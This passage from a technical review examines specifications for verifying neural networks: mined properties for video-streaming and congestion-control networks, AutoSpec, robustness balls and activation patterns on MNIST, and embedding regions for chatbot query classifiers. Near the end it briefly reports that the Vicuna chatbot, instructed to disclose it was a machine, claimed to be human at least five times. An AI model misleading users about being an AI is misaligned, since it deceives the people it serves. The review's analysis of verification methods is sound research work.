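It isn't clear which properties these were. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) describes that year's computer systems benchmark as two database tasks, with neither video nor congestion control. Chaudhary and colleagues elsewhere link their small and big Pensieve networks to the 2024 contest, so they may have given the wrong year. The finding is still plausible for benchmark properties of this kind, because Lin and colleagues generate theirs from templates with a random seed and adjust the width of the ranges to make the problems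 easier or harder for verifiers, and neither step requires a recorded input.

Zero support doesn't prove that a region is unrealistic. Pensieve has 48 inputs, and a property that narrowly bounds all of them will almost never cover a recorded observation, just as a small epsilon-ball around one photograph rarely contains another photograph. The mined properties bound only four inputs, which greatly increases their support.

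### Was the comparison fair?

Because the properties of Eliyahu and colleagues are temporal, Chaudhary and colleagues had to convert them into rules about single decisions. The converted rules forbid the lowest rate as soon as the buffer exceeds 4 seconds and recent downloads took less than 4 seconds each. But if a connection delivers a 300 kbps chunk in just under 4 seconds, a 750 kbps chunk would take almost 10, and the video would freeze with little more than 4 seconds in the buffer. The original property requires the player to leave the lowest rate only "eventually", which gives it time to build up a buffer first. Dropping "eventually" probably explains some of the low confidence of the hand-written rules.

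Lin and colleagues keep some of the timing by joining several copies of a network in a chain, so that each decision feeds into the next, and requiring the right behaviour after a fixed number of steps. This replaces "eventually" with "within k steps". The method works for their copies of Aurora, but α,β-CROWN did not support an operation that the chained version of Pensieve needs.

The mined properties also have an obvious advantage on the two algorithms they came from, but, surprisingly, those algorithms don't always satisfy them. Predictive control violates at least one applicable property in 13% of the covered cases. In congestion control, the confidence is 0.75 to 0.82 across training and test recordings, so BBR and Cubic violate their own mined rule about one time in four or five.

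The boxes explain at least some of this. One of the 30 properties covers buffers from 4 to 10.9 seconds and forbids 2850 kbps. Another has a much smaller box entirely inside that one and permits 300, 750 and 2850 kbps. SpecTRA permits only rates that a reference chose, so at least one reference must have chosen 2850 kbps somewhere in the small box, where the larger property forbids it. The clump of cells behind the larger property contained no cell with 2850 kbps, but the box drawn around the clump included other cells that did. The 2850 kbps choice presumably came from predictive control, because the buffer-based algorithm picks low rates when the buffer is this low.

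Adding a third trusted algorithm might not help. Chaudhary and colleagues stopped at two because they expect that more would leave fewer interesting cells, since the pooled choices can only grow. Whether a cell counts as "interesting" therefore depends partly on how many trusted algorithms SpecTRA uses.

### Reading the thirty properties together

Chaudhary and colleagues print all 30 video properties, so a reader can check by hand whether a broken network would satisfy them. Each of the 30 permits 750 kbps, so a network that ignored its inputs and always returned 750 would satisfy the whole set, with a confidence of 1.0 on any data, even though viewers with fast connections would see a blurry picture for the entire film. A network that always returned 300 would break only one property, the one above that forbids the lowest rate.

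The set mostly forbids the network from choosing high rates. One property has a box that contains the boxes of the other 29. It covers buffers from 4 to 14.8 seconds, with each of the last three downloads taking between 0.2 and 11.8 seconds, and it requires only that the network not pick 4300 kbps. The whole set therefore has the same support as this one box, and much of the 0.96 comes from a rule that excludes one of six rates.

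Combined with the property that forbids 2850 kbps, the set roughly requires a rate of at most 1850 kbps when the buffer is below 10.9 seconds and at most 2850 kbps when it is below 14.8 seconds. The smaller boxes add exceptions, some of which look strange when read alone, such as permitting 300, 750 and 2850 kbps but not 1200. These limits are close to what the buffer-based algorithm does, but a different choice may be better for a network. If its speed measurements show that the connection is fast, it can safely choose a high rate with a small buffer. Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge the risk of copying the older algorithm's behavior and call the mined properties guidance rather than strict requirements.

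The mined properties require nothing when the buffer holds more than 14.8 seconds of video, and Pensieve seems to spend most of its time there. Across the training and test recordings, only 13% to 31% of its decisions fall within the mined regions, while a buffer-based player rarely leaves them. The reference algorithms and the network lead the system into different situations, so recordings of the reference algorithms provide the least information about the situations in which the network makes most of its decisions. An engineer could fill part of the gap by hand, for instance by requiring at least 1200 kbps when the buffer is nearly full and the connection is fast. This requirement would also rule out the network that always returns 750 kbps.

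### A rule that no sensible controller can keep

The single property for congestion control covers a very large box of inputs. The delay may be falling steeply or rising, it may be up to 1.88 times the lowest delay seen, and the sender may have sent up to 17 packets for each one acknowledged. SpecTRA needs a finite list of outputs, so Chaudhary and colleagues replaced Aurora's real-valued change in sending rate with its sign, which can be "+", "−" or "0". The property requires "+" or "−", so it rules out only leaving the rate exactly the same.

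Nearly any network seems likely to pass this property in tests, because a computed real number is almost never exactly 0. All the Aurora networks have a confidence of 1.0 with a support of at least 0.96.

For a verifier, the property is a very different demand. Aurora's output varies continuously with its inputs, since the network consists of sums, products and the smooth tanh function, and a box has no gaps. If the network raises the rate at one point in the box and lowers it at another, the output must be 0 somewhere on the line between them, and that input is a counterexample. A network can therefore satisfy the property only if it raises the rate everywhere in this huge region or lowers it everywhere, and neither kind of network could control congestion.

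α,β-CROWN ran out of time, set at ten minutes, on all three versions of Aurora. Chaudhary and colleagues take the timeouts as a sign that the property is challenging for today's verifiers. A likely reason is that the counterexamples form a thin surface between raising and lowering, which a search can approach without ever landing on it. Treating changes below some small threshold as "0" would make violations easy to find, and the engineer would then see at once that something is wrong with the rule. It is also doubtful in its own right, since BBR leaves its rate unchanged in about a fifth of the covered test cases, and holding steady is reasonable when a connection is full.

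### Counterexamples in the video network

On the 30 video properties the verifier did get answers:

| Pensieve version | Proved | Violated | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Original size | 2 | 22 | 6 |
| Big | 1 | 28 | 1 |

Of the 90 results for the mined properties, 70 are violations, while all 90 checks of the hand-written properties in NN4SysBench proved that the networks satisfy them. Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that the networks may not be trustworthy enough for practical use.

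That conclusion needs some caution, because in recorded use the same networks met the mined properties in 96% to 99% of the covered cases. The violations may be the rare failures that verification is meant to find, or they may involve inputs that cannot occur. The properties bound four of the network's inputs, and for the others Chaudhary and colleagues let the verifier use any value within the range seen in the recordings. But those inputs depend on each other, because the measured speed of a download is its size divided by its time. The verifier can therefore combine a very slow download with a very high measured speed, which no video player will report. Recomputing the speed from the size and time in each counterexample would show how many of the 70 violations remain.

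Chaudhary and colleagues also looked for extreme mistakes with a gradient-based attack, which changes an input step by step towards the output the attacker wants. They describe two on the big network:

- With only one chunk in the buffer and a slow last download, the network picks 4300 kbps. The buffer-based algorithm picks 300. If the other inputs are consistent with this situation, the network's choice is hard to defend.
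- With a well-filled buffer, a slow last download and fast ones before it, the network picks 300 kbps. The buffer-based algorithm picks 1850. Here the network may simply be careful, since a sudden slow download can be the first sign of a failing connection.

Both inputs count as violations, although only the one with the nearly empty buffer looks clearly like a mistake.

### Properties from labelled data

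An engineer who has the correct answers doesn't need an older program to mine properties from. *AutoSpec* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) generates properties from labelled examples with a decision tree, which splits the data by simple questions such as "is x₁ at most 0.5?". The answers along each path through the tree define a box of inputs. The property for that box requires the network to output the most common label among the box's examples. If the output is a number, the property requires a value within one standard deviation of the examples' average, which for bell-shaped data excludes about a third of the examples the property came from.

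They tested this on four tasks and compared it with two simpler methods, a regular grid and clustering. Their main score, F1, combines precision, which is the same as confidence, with recall, which measures how much of the data the properties cover:

| Task | Inputs | AutoSpec | Grid | Clustering | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy spiral | 2 | 99.6 | 96.9 | 90.4 | – |
| Predicting mobile upload speed | 4 | 83.6 | 87.2 | 82.1 | 54.2 |
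| Detecting network intrusions | 78 | 99.98 | timeout | 93.7 | – |
| Choosing a 5G radio beam | 4096 | 60.4 | timeout | 16.7 | – |

Jin and colleagues report an average gain of 68% over the next best method. Nearly all of it comes from the radio beam task, where their method scores more than three times as high as clustering but still poorly. On upload speed, the only task with hand-written properties, the plain grid did best.

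The expert properties for upload speed follow two principles: a steady rise or fall in the last four measurements will continue, and a stable speed will stay stable. They cover about 41% of the test data and are right in 90% of the covered cases, the highest precision of the four methods. AutoSpec covers practically everything and is right in 72% of cases, and it ranks higher on F1 because that score rewards coverage. For verification the ranking could easily be the reverse, because checking a network against a property that is wrong for 28% of real cases would find violations even if the network predicted all those cases correctly.

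The speed unit reported with the hand-written properties also looks wrong. The paper's appendix gives the highest observed upload speed as 919,264 Mbps, about 919 gigabits per second, which is far more than a mobile base station carries. A wrong unit would not change the properties, because they use ten equal speed levels, but it would mislead a reviewer if someone converted those levels back into speeds.

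AutoSpec attaches a statistical guarantee to each property, but a property can meet it vacuously. Jin and colleagues count an example as an error only if it lies in the property's box and has the wrong output, so every example outside the box counts as correct. If a box contains 100 of 50,000 examples, all with the wrong output, the property's accuracy is still 99.8%, and the guarantee is at least 99.25% accuracy with 95% confidence. A property with an empty box would score 100%. On the radio beams, every AutoSpec property passed the test of its guarantee, although only 43% of the covered examples had the required output.

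Computing the accuracy only from examples inside the box would fix this, but the guarantees for small boxes would be much weaker. Jin and colleagues also calculate the guarantee from the same examples that produced the property, while the theorem behind it assumes the property was fixed before anyone drew the data. Calculating it from a separate set of examples would remove that problem.

They also used the upload-speed properties to check a small network, and found inputs with steadily rising speeds for which it predicted a sharp drop. A person would probably call this a mistake. But the network and the properties both came from the same dataset, so an error in those recordings could affect both, and the verifier would not detect it.

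## Handwritten digits: verified regions without test images, and activation patterns mined from the network

There is no older program from which to mine the properties of a handwritten 1, and nobody can describe one as bounds on 784 pixels. Researchers who verify image classifiers therefore mostly settle for local robustness around labelled images. In *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, Geng, Le and colleagues (2023) call this approach "data as specification" and compare it to overfitting, since each property covers only one known image and its close surroundings. They found that such regions contained no new images from the standard collection of handwritten digits.

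### How far apart two images of the same digit are

The collection, MNIST, has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Whether a test image t lies in the epsilon-ball around a training image x depends on the largest difference at any single pixel:

d(t, x) = maxᵢ |tᵢ − xᵢ|

Geng and colleagues computed this distance for all pairs of images with the same label. For every digit, the smallest distance was well above 0.05, the largest epsilon in the 2021 verification contest. Even if a verifier proved robustness at that epsilon around every training image, the verified region would contain none of the test images. Geng, Wang and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* that balls with an epsilon of 0.2, the largest in the 2024 contest, also contain no test images.

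The distances are so large because pen strokes have sharp edges. Shifting a handwritten 1 a single pixel to the left changes some pixels from black to white, a difference of about 1, although a person would hardly notice the shift.

Anyone can run a version of this test on another dataset, without a network or a verifier:

1. Scale the inputs the way the network receives them, because epsilon refers to that scale, and remove duplicates.
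2. For each test input, compute the distance to every training input and keep the smallest.
3. Count the test inputs whose smallest distance is at most epsilon. Their share is the most that the balls can cover, even if the verifier proves all of them.
4. Among these, look for test inputs that lie in the ball of a training input with a different label. There the robustness property demands the wrong class.

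The share in step 3 is the support of the whole set of robustness properties, measured on the test data. For MNIST the program must check 600 million pairs, but it can stop comparing a pair as soon as one pixel differs by more than epsilon. Step 4 goes beyond the work of Geng and colleagues, who compared only images with the same label.

Much larger balls can also fail because they contain inputs that the network labels as another digit. Geng and colleagues show a test image of a 1 whose closest training image is 0.5294 away. An attack found an input only 0.2 away from that training image that the network classifies as an 8, so no ball around the training image that reaches the test image can be verified. A more robust network might allow a larger ball, but every network has a limit. A plain grey image with all pixels at 0.5 differs from any other image by at most 0.5 at each pixel. With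 an epsilon of 0.5, the balls around a 1 and an 8 both contain the grey image, and no network can give it both labels. The test image, at 0.5294, is beyond that limit.

Local robustness is still useful for checking whether a small disturbance of a known input can change the network's answer. A violation within 0.05 of a real digit matters even if the ball around that digit contains few test images. If the verifier proves robustness around 93 of 100 randomly chosen images, it would probably do so for a similar share of future images from the same source. Checking a particular new image still requires running the verifier on a ball around it.

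### Neurons instead of pixels

Geng and colleagues propose describing a digit by which neurons are on and which are off when the network processes it. A ReLU neuron is on if its output is positive and off if its output is 0. A neural activation pattern is a pair (A, D) of lists of neurons. An input follows the pattern if every neuron in A is on and every neuron in D is off. Neurons on neither list can be on or off.

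Their mining algorithm only has to count. It runs all training images of one digit through the network and records, for each neuron, the share of images that turn it on. For a threshold δ above 0.5, the neuron goes

- into A if the share is at least δ,
- into D if the share is at most 1 − δ,
- on neither list otherwise.

They illustrate this with a small network that has six neurons and separates ten green points from ten red ones. The points produce these states, with + for on and − for off:

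| Colour | State of neurons 1 to 6 | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Green | + − − + − + | 8 |
| Green | + + − + − + | 2 |
| Red | + + − − + − | 7 |
| Red | − + − − + − | 2 |
| Red | + + − − + + | 1 |

At δ = 1.0, a neuron enters the pattern only if all ten points agree on its state. For green, neuron 2 is free and the pattern is (+, free, −, +, −, +). For red, neurons 1 and 6 are free and the pattern is (free, +, −, −, +, free). At δ = 0.9, the red pattern also requires neuron 6 to be off, because it is off for nine of the ten red points. The remaining point no longer follows the pattern.

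The paper mistakenly swaps neurons 4 and 5 in the red pattern, printing it as (free, +, −, +, −, free). Two green points match the printed pattern, and no red point does.

The threshold δ applies to each neuron separately, so the share of images that follow the whole pattern can be much smaller than δ. If a pattern has several hundred neurons and each may deviate from it on 1% of the images, many images can deviate at one neuron or more. The paper's formal definition requires the whole pattern to hold for a share of at least δ, and Geng and colleagues call their counting method approximate.

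### Two checks on a pattern

A mined pattern is only a candidate. The robustness check asks whether the network gives the right class to every input that follows it. For the digit 1 and the network's scores F, the property is

for all x, x follows P₁ ⇒ F(x)₁ > F(x)ⱼ for every other digit j

This has the usual form of a property, except that the precondition constrains hidden neurons instead of pixels. An ordinary verifier can check it, and Geng and colleagues used Marabou. The pattern also makes verification easier, because the verifier doesn't have to consider both states of a neuron that the pattern fixes.

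The vacuity check needs no solver here, since any image that follows the pattern shows that the region is not empty.

The non-ambiguity check asks whether one input can follow the patterns of two different digits:

for all x and all i ≠ j, x follows Pᵢ ⇒ x does not follow Pⱼ

If a neuron must be on in one pattern and off in the other, no input can follow both, so that pair needs no verifier. In the small network, neurons 4 and 5 separate green from red in this way, though the paper mistakenly states that the property fails in this case. For pairs without such a neuron, Marabou has to search for an input that follows both patterns.

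If a verifier has proved the robustness property for two patterns, non-ambiguity follows for that pair, because the network cannot rank two digits first at once. Checking non-ambiguity adds information only when at least one of the two robustness proofs is missing.

### The digit 1 at four thresholds

The MNIST test set has 1,135 images of a 1. Geng and colleagues counted how many of them follow the mined pattern, and how many images of other digits do:

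| δ | Images of a 1 that follow the pattern | Share | Images of other digits that follow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1,124 | 99.0% | 8 |
| 0.99 | 959 | 84.5% | 0 |
| 0.95 | 456 | 40.2% | 0 |
| 0.90 | 126 | 11.1% | 0 |

At δ = 1.00 the pattern covers nearly every image of a 1, but the robustness property is false. Even within 0.2 of a single training image, Marabou found inputs that follow the pattern but that the network classifies as 0, 2, 8 or 9. At 0.99 Marabou proved the property for the entire input space. The proof also holds at 0.95 and 0.90, since lowering δ only adds neurons to the pattern and shrinks the region. But the region at 0.90 excludes nine out of ten images of a 1, so 0.99 is the best of the four values.

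Non-ambiguity changes between the same two thresholds. At δ = 1.00, Geng and colleagues could construct an input for any pair of digits that follows both patterns. At 0.99, they proved that no such input exists for any pair. They explain this by the number of neurons in the patterns, but it also matters which neurons are missing. The neurons that distinguish a 1 from a 7 are on for almost all images of one digit and off for almost all images of the other. At δ = 1.00, a single sloppy 1 among several thousand is enough to remove such a neuron from the pattern, which leaves mostly neurons that behave alike for every digit. The paper's figures fit this account. Each pattern shares 93% to 98% of its neurons with the most similar other pattern at 1.00, and 83% to 91% at 0.99.

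### What the 84% covers

In the abstract of the published paper, Geng and colleagues claim that their method still recalls "84% of the data on MNIST". The introduction has the more careful "up to 84%", and the experiments section shows that the figure is for the digit 1 alone, with 959 out of 1,135 images recalled. The abstract of the 2022 preprint by Geng, Le and colleagues, which has the same title, also says "84% of the data on MNIST".

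At δ = 0.99, 7,815 of the 10,000 test images (78%) follow the pattern of their own digit. The share is highest for the digit 1 and lowest for the digit 8, where 696 of 974 images (71%) follow the pattern.

The verified region contains only 959 test images, just under 10% of the test set rather than 78%, because the paper reports a proof over the whole input space only for the digit 1. Geng and colleagues also combined patterns with balls, so that the property covers only inputs that lie in the ball and follow the pattern. They chose seven images for which plain robustness was known to fail. With the patterns at 0.99, Marabou proved the property for all seven with balls of radius 0.05 and for six with balls of radius 0.3. The network classifies the remaining image as a 9. Within 0.3 of it, Marabou found an input that follows the pattern for 9 but that the network classifies as a 4. This input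 is also a counterexample to the pattern without the ball, at least on the four-layer network used in that experiment, so a proof for 9 over the whole input space seems impossible.

Combining patterns with balls is also how Geng and colleagues handled CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They again picked seven images with known adversarial examples. At δ = 1.0 there was no pattern at all, presumably because no neuron behaves the same way for every picture in a class. These are the images, out of seven, for which Marabou proved the property:

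| Epsilon | δ = 0.99 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.024 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.12 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The paper highlights the 3 of 7 at an epsilon of 0.12, ten times the usual bound. A picture has 3,072 input values, so a ball ten times as wide in each has 10³⁰⁷² times the volume. But the proof covers only the part of the ball where inputs follow the pattern, and the size of that part is unknown. Following the contest format, the proof also rules out confusion with only one of the nine other classes. Geng and colleagues don't report how many CIFAR-10 test images follow the patterns. On MNIST, only 8% of test images did at a δ of 0.90.

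### Patterns from a decision tree

Using neuron states as preconditions is an older idea. In *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) wanted to find properties of a trained network automatically. They compare the states of its neurons to the branches taken in a run of an ordinary program. They require each pattern to be minimal, meaning that the property fails if any neuron is dropped from the pattern.

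Their running example has two inputs and two hidden layers. The first layer computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂). If the first of these neurons is on and the second is off, the network predicts class 1, whatever the remaining neurons do. This pattern means x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, a region that a person can draw. In general, if a pattern fixes every neuron that feeds into the ones it mentions, its region is convex and can be described by a list of linear inequalities.

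A pattern that fixes all neurons tends to define a tiny region, which may contain only one known image and a few nearly identical inputs. Gopinath and colleagues therefore also look at patterns within a single hidden layer. Each of these corresponds to many convex regions and can group images that the network processes similarly.

They find these layer patterns by training a decision tree that splits on whether individual neurons are on, whereas AutoSpec's trees split on the inputs. Each path that ends in one output class gives a candidate pattern, which a verifier can then try to prove. Where a proof would take too long, they suggest measuring how often the property holds on held-out data.

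Gopinath and colleagues warn that an activation pattern from a layer too close to the output gives an uninteresting property, because the pattern may cover every input that produces the same output. The precondition is then little more than a rewording of the postcondition.

They used the patterns to explain predictions, investigate misclassified digits and split long proofs about ACAS Xu into shorter ones. In one application, the program can skip the rest of the network if an early layer shows a pattern that guarantees the class. The version of the paper now online corrects the definitions of three ACAS Xu properties that they had checked, so hand-written properties caused problems here too. *Prophecy* (2025) presents a tool for this kind of inference and a first investigation of models that combine vision and language.

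### Patterns with fewer neurons

The counting method puts every neuron that behaves consistently into the pattern, whether or not the proof needs it. In their 2025 paper, Geng and colleagues remove the unnecessary ones. Dropping a neuron never shrinks the set of images the pattern covers, but it can make the proof fail. They call a pattern minimal if dropping any of its neurons makes the property fail. A network can have several minimal patterns of different sizes.

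They present three algorithms:

- **Coarsen** drops neurons one at a time, like the input constraints in the vacuity checks, and puts a neuron back if Marabou can no longer prove the property.
- **StochCoarsen** drops a random group of neurons at once and keeps the smaller pattern if the proof succeeds.
- **OptAdvPrune** starts from adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attack has altered until the network gets them wrong. It keeps the neurons whose state in some adversarial example differs from the pattern, since those could be what excludes the example. It drops the others and calls the verifier only at the end. If the proof fails, it generates more adversarial examples.

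For the digit 1 on the four-layer network, with 256 neurons in each layer, the results were:

| Method | Neurons in the pattern | Calls to the verifier | Test images of a 1 covered | Estimated volume of the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, δ = 0.99 | 745 | 1 | 70.1% | 1 |
| Coarsen | 491 | 745 | 98.6% | 10⁶ |
| StochCoarsen | 559 | 27 | 93.7% | 10³ |
| OptAdvPrune | 630 | 18 | 85.5% | 10² |

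Digits 0 and 4 give similar results, with 480 and 506 neurons after Coarsen and coverage of 98.8% and 97.5%. For the other seven digits, the appendix mostly repeats the rows for 0, 1 and 4 to the second decimal, which looks like a copying mistake.

The 70.1% in the top row differs from the 84% in the 2023 paper, although the method, threshold and digit are the same. The 84% may come from the six-layer network that Geng and colleagues also used, but they don't specify which network the figure is for.

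Coarsen's pattern is minimal only with respect to what Marabou could prove within five minutes per call, because a neuron stayed in the pattern if the call timed out. StochCoarsen's 27 calls are too few to show that all 559 neurons are necessary. Each neuron would need its own counterexample, one that agrees with the pattern everywhere except at that neuron.

The volumes are rough estimates. In their longer preprint, Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) pick a training image near the middle of the region, raise and lower each pixel's value until the image no longer follows the pattern, and multiply the resulting ranges. They warn that the estimate is badly biased if the starting image is close to a corner of the region.

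Still, one verified activation pattern with 491 neurons covers nearly all images of the digit 1, whereas a ball around a training image covers no test images.

### The network as its own reference

The value of this coverage is open to doubt because the pattern comes from the same network that the property is supposed to check. The pattern may just describe the network's existing behavior, including its mistakes.

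The braking network described at the beginning has a single neuron, which is on exactly when the car brakes, so the property "if the neuron is on, the car brakes" holds. It also holds for the faulty version with the inputs swapped, which makes the car brake when the road ahead is clear.

Geng and colleagues' method is not quite as circular, because people labelled the images it mines for patterns. If the network took most images of a 1 for a 7, the pattern mined from them would lead to the output 7 and the robustness check would fail. But labels don't help against a mistake that the training and test data share. Suppose the scanner had left a white dot in one corner of every image of a 1, and the network had learned to look only for the dot. The images of a 1 would then share a pattern, Marabou could prove that every input with this pattern is classified as a 1, and the test images of a 1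 would follow it. An 8 with a dot in that corner would follow it too, so the proof would guarantee that the network classifies it as a 1.

Enlarging the region makes the circularity worse. The largest region in which the network always answers "1" is the set of all inputs for which it answers "1", and any network satisfies the property on that region. Minimal patterns bring the verified region closer to this set. The best evidence is an experiment on a two-class breast cancer dataset, where Coarsen reduced the patterns from 102 and 93 neurons to 31 and 32. The reported coverage of 95.35% and 94.37% matches 41 of 43 test cases in one class and 67 of 71 in the other, or 108 of 114 in total. The network's accuracy in the 2024 preprint, 95.61%, corresponds to 109 of 114. The verified regions therefore contain all but one of the cases that the network gets right, so the coverage is almost the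 same as the network's accuracy.

In an ACAS Xu illustration, Geng and colleagues apply the method to the region where the advice is "weak left". A coarser pattern raises the verified share of the area from 21% to 54%. The proof would still succeed if the network's advice in part of that region led to a collision, as in some of the cases that Bak and Tran found.

Geng and colleagues defend deriving the property from the trained network. They argue that writing a proper specification for images is no easier than programming the classifier by hand, so the specification has to be learned. This is a good argument against hand-written pixel bounds, but it does not show that the specification must be learned from the network under test. Where older programs exist, as in video streaming, they can supply properties that are independent of the network. For digits, the labelled images are the only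 independent source. The proof connects the pattern only to the network's output, so any evidence that the pattern relates to the digit 1 comes from those images.

**Unreadable regions.** A person can review a property such as "within 20 metres" but not a list of 491 neurons. Geng and colleagues expect smaller patterns to be easier to translate into rules people can understand, but leave that translation to future work. They also suspect that on and off may be too coarse a description of a neuron. Instead of reading the pattern, they made heat maps for VGG-19, a large image classifier, showing which parts of a photograph matter most for its decision. The maps looked nearly the same with only the neurons in the pattern kept. This suggests that the pattern preserves which parts of the photograph the network relies on, but the network may rely on the wrong parts.

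A pattern is also tied to one set of weights. After retraining, neuron 300 may respond to something else, so the engineer has to mine a new pattern and cannot use the old one to check whether the new network got worse. The 2023 paper calls the pattern "a reasonable machine-checkable definition of digit 1 in MNIST", with the qualification "to some extent", but it is odd for a definition to change with every training run.

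**Unnatural images.** The proof for the digit 1 covers every 784-pixel image that follows the pattern, and many of these probably look like noise. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their regions contain "both garbage and good images", but argue that a proof over such a region is a strong sign of robustness. They also consider any counterexample useful, because a natural-looking one reveals an error in the network and a garbage image shows that the pattern needs refining.

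Including noise in the region is reasonable for a successful proof, because it only makes the statement stronger. But if the proof fails, somebody has to look at each counterexample and decide whether it is noise or a recognisable digit. The property also requires the network to classify noise in the region as a 1, so a better network that refused to classify noise would violate it. The region's volume grew by an estimated factor of a million, but that doesn't show how many of the added images a person would recognise as a 1. Sampling some inputs from the region and looking at them would be an easy test. Other researchers restrict the precondition to images that a generative model can produce.

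**Doubtful labels.** When test images follow the pattern of the wrong digit, Geng and colleagues often blame the label. They print 28 such images and argue that a person would agree with the network's classification. Some MNIST digits are hard to read, but the printed images follow patterns with δ = 1.0, which failed both checks. The paper's opening figure includes an image labelled 7 that is said to follow the verified pattern for 1, but by the paper's own counts no image of another digit follows that pattern at δ = 0.99. Geng and colleagues also suggest that all images of a digit would follow its pattern if there were no such noisy samples. At δ = 0.99, 2,185 test images don't follow the pattern of their own digit, which is far too many to be labelling errors.

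Patterns may be more useful as a warning signal during operation than as a specification. At δ = 0.99, 7,839 test images follow some digit's pattern, and only 24 of these follow the wrong digit's pattern. The other 2,161 follow none, and a system could pass them to a person. This use depends on how often the patterns agree with the labels on new data. It doesn't depend on the proof, because a program that has computed all the neuron states already has the network's answer.

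Geng and colleagues tested a similar use on VGG-19, which is too large for a verifier. They generated 100 adversarial examples for each selected photograph, and the patterns rejected all of them. This is less impressive for the patterns from OptAdvPrune, which selects neurons using the same two attack methods that generated the examples, but the patterns from plain counting did equally well. Neither attack was designed to produce examples that follow the pattern, and an attacker who knew about the check would try to do that.

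## Sentence classifiers: verified regions that contain no sentences

A person can display and inspect any point in a region for the handwritten digit 1, even if the region is full of noise. This is impossible with text, because most of the inputs a verifier considers don't correspond to any sentence. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, studied this problem on two small classifiers that could screen questions to a chatbot.

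One classifier recognises people asking whether they are talking to a machine, because new legislation forbids chatbots to mislead users about this. Its dataset has 6,800 sentences, half of them positive, meaning that the chatbot should disclose what it is. The other classifier recognises medical questions, so that the chatbot can decline to give advice. Its dataset has 2,917 queries from Reddit. Casadio and colleagues first tried instructing Vicuna, a chatbot from 2023, to give a fixed reply to questions about its identity. Vicuna reached an F1 score of only 54% and claimed to be human at least five times.

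Both classifiers work in two stages. Sentence-BERT, a language model with 22 million parameters, turns the sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. A network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons then takes 30 numbers per sentence as input and picks the class. It correctly classifies 93.6% of the robot test questions and 94.5% of the medical ones. The verifier checks only this second stage.

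### Vectors without sentences

A good encoder places sentences with similar meanings close together in a continuous space of 30 numbers. But sentences are separate objects, so in general no sentence has an embedding exactly halfway between those of "Are you a robot?" and "Am I speaking with a person?" The encoder also can't convert a point back into a sentence.

Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. In the simplest case, a verifier treats a yes/no input, encoded as 0 or 1, as any number from 0 to 1, including meaningless values such as 0.97. The exact precondition would be "x = 0 or x = 1", but with twenty such inputs the verifier may have to check over a million combinations, so specifications usually allow the whole range instead.

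In this case the gap matters little for a proof, because a postcondition that holds for every number from 0 to 1 also holds for 0 and for 1. A counterexample at 0.97 is a false alarm, which the engineer can easily recognize.

Neither safeguard exists for sentences. An author can't list all the ways of asking a question as alternatives in the precondition. A counterexample is a list of 30 numbers, and no one can tell by looking at it whether a user could type something that produces it. Even a proof may be of little use, because the region may contain no sentence except the one it started from. The region would still pass the vacuity check, which requires only a single point.

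### Two percentages

Casadio and colleagues measure a set of regions S₁ to S_l in two ways. Verifiability is the share of regions for which the verifier proves that the network gives the right class everywhere:

W = (number of regions proved) / l

Generalisability is the share of a target set V of embedded sentences that lies in at least one region:

G = |V ∩ (S₁ ∪ … ∪ S_l)| / |V|

It is a close relative of support in the video streaming work, with generated sentences in place of recorded observations.

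In a toy example, each sentence is embedded as two numbers. Two training questions have embeddings (0.20, 0.30) and (0.60, 0.70), and four paraphrases have embeddings (0.23, 0.31), (0.17, 0.28), (0.64, 0.69) and (0.58, 0.74). The network classifies an input as a "robot question" whenever its two numbers add up to more than 0.42.

With an epsilon of 0.01, the lowest sum is 0.19 + 0.29 = 0.48 in the first square and 1.28 in the second. The verifier proves the property for both squares, so verifiability is 100%. But every paraphrase differs from its original by at least 0.03 in some coordinate, so generalisability is 0%.

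With an epsilon of 0.05, all four paraphrases lie inside the squares, so generalisability rises to 100%. But the first square now reaches down to (0.15, 0.25), where the coordinates sum to only 0.40 and the network gives the wrong class, so verifiability falls to 50%.

Casadio and colleagues found this trade-off in their experiments. Enlarging a region can only add sentences to it, but it can also add points that the network gets wrong.

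### Cubes, clusters and edited sentences

They drew regions only around the positive sentences, because the negative ones have no meaning in common. The smallest regions were cubes around each sentence with an epsilon of 0.005, which gives sides of length 0.01. In 30 dimensions, such a cube has a volume of 0.01³⁰, or 10⁻⁶⁰.

The largest region was a single box around all the positive sentences. Such a box also contains negative sentences, so the algorithm shrinks it. For each negative sentence inside, it finds the nearer face in every dimension and counts how many positive sentences the box would lose if that face moved just past the negative one. It then moves the face that loses the fewest positive sentences.

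Suppose the positive sentences in two dimensions are at (0.1, 0.2), (0.6, 0.25), (0.3, 0.8) and (0.9, 0.5), and a negative one is at (0.8, 0.3). The algorithm moves the right-hand face left past 0.8, which loses one positive sentence, because moving the bottom face up past 0.3 would lose two.

Shrinking the box removes the negative sentence but may leave some of its paraphrases inside. Casadio and colleagues point out that if the network classifies any remaining paraphrases correctly, no verifier can prove the property for that box. The error would then be in the property, which requires the network to misclassify those paraphrases.

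Between the two extremes, they sorted the positive sentences into 50 to 250 clusters and drew a box around each. They also rotated the data before drawing any box, to reduce the empty space inside. If the points lie along a diagonal from (0, 0) to (2, 2), an upright box around them has an area of 4 and is nearly all empty. Rotating the points by 45 degrees lines them up with one axis, so a long, thin box can hold them. Singular value decomposition, a standard matrix method, gives the rotation by finding the directions in which the data vary most.

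Their last kind of region uses the meaning of the text. They take one sentence, such as "Can u tell me if you are a chatbot?", and a program makes small edits to it, such as dropping a word, repeating one, swapping two or changing the tense. The original and six edited versions give seven points, and the region is the smallest box around them. For medical queries, which are harder to edit by rule, they use Polyjuice, a language model that rewrites sentences.

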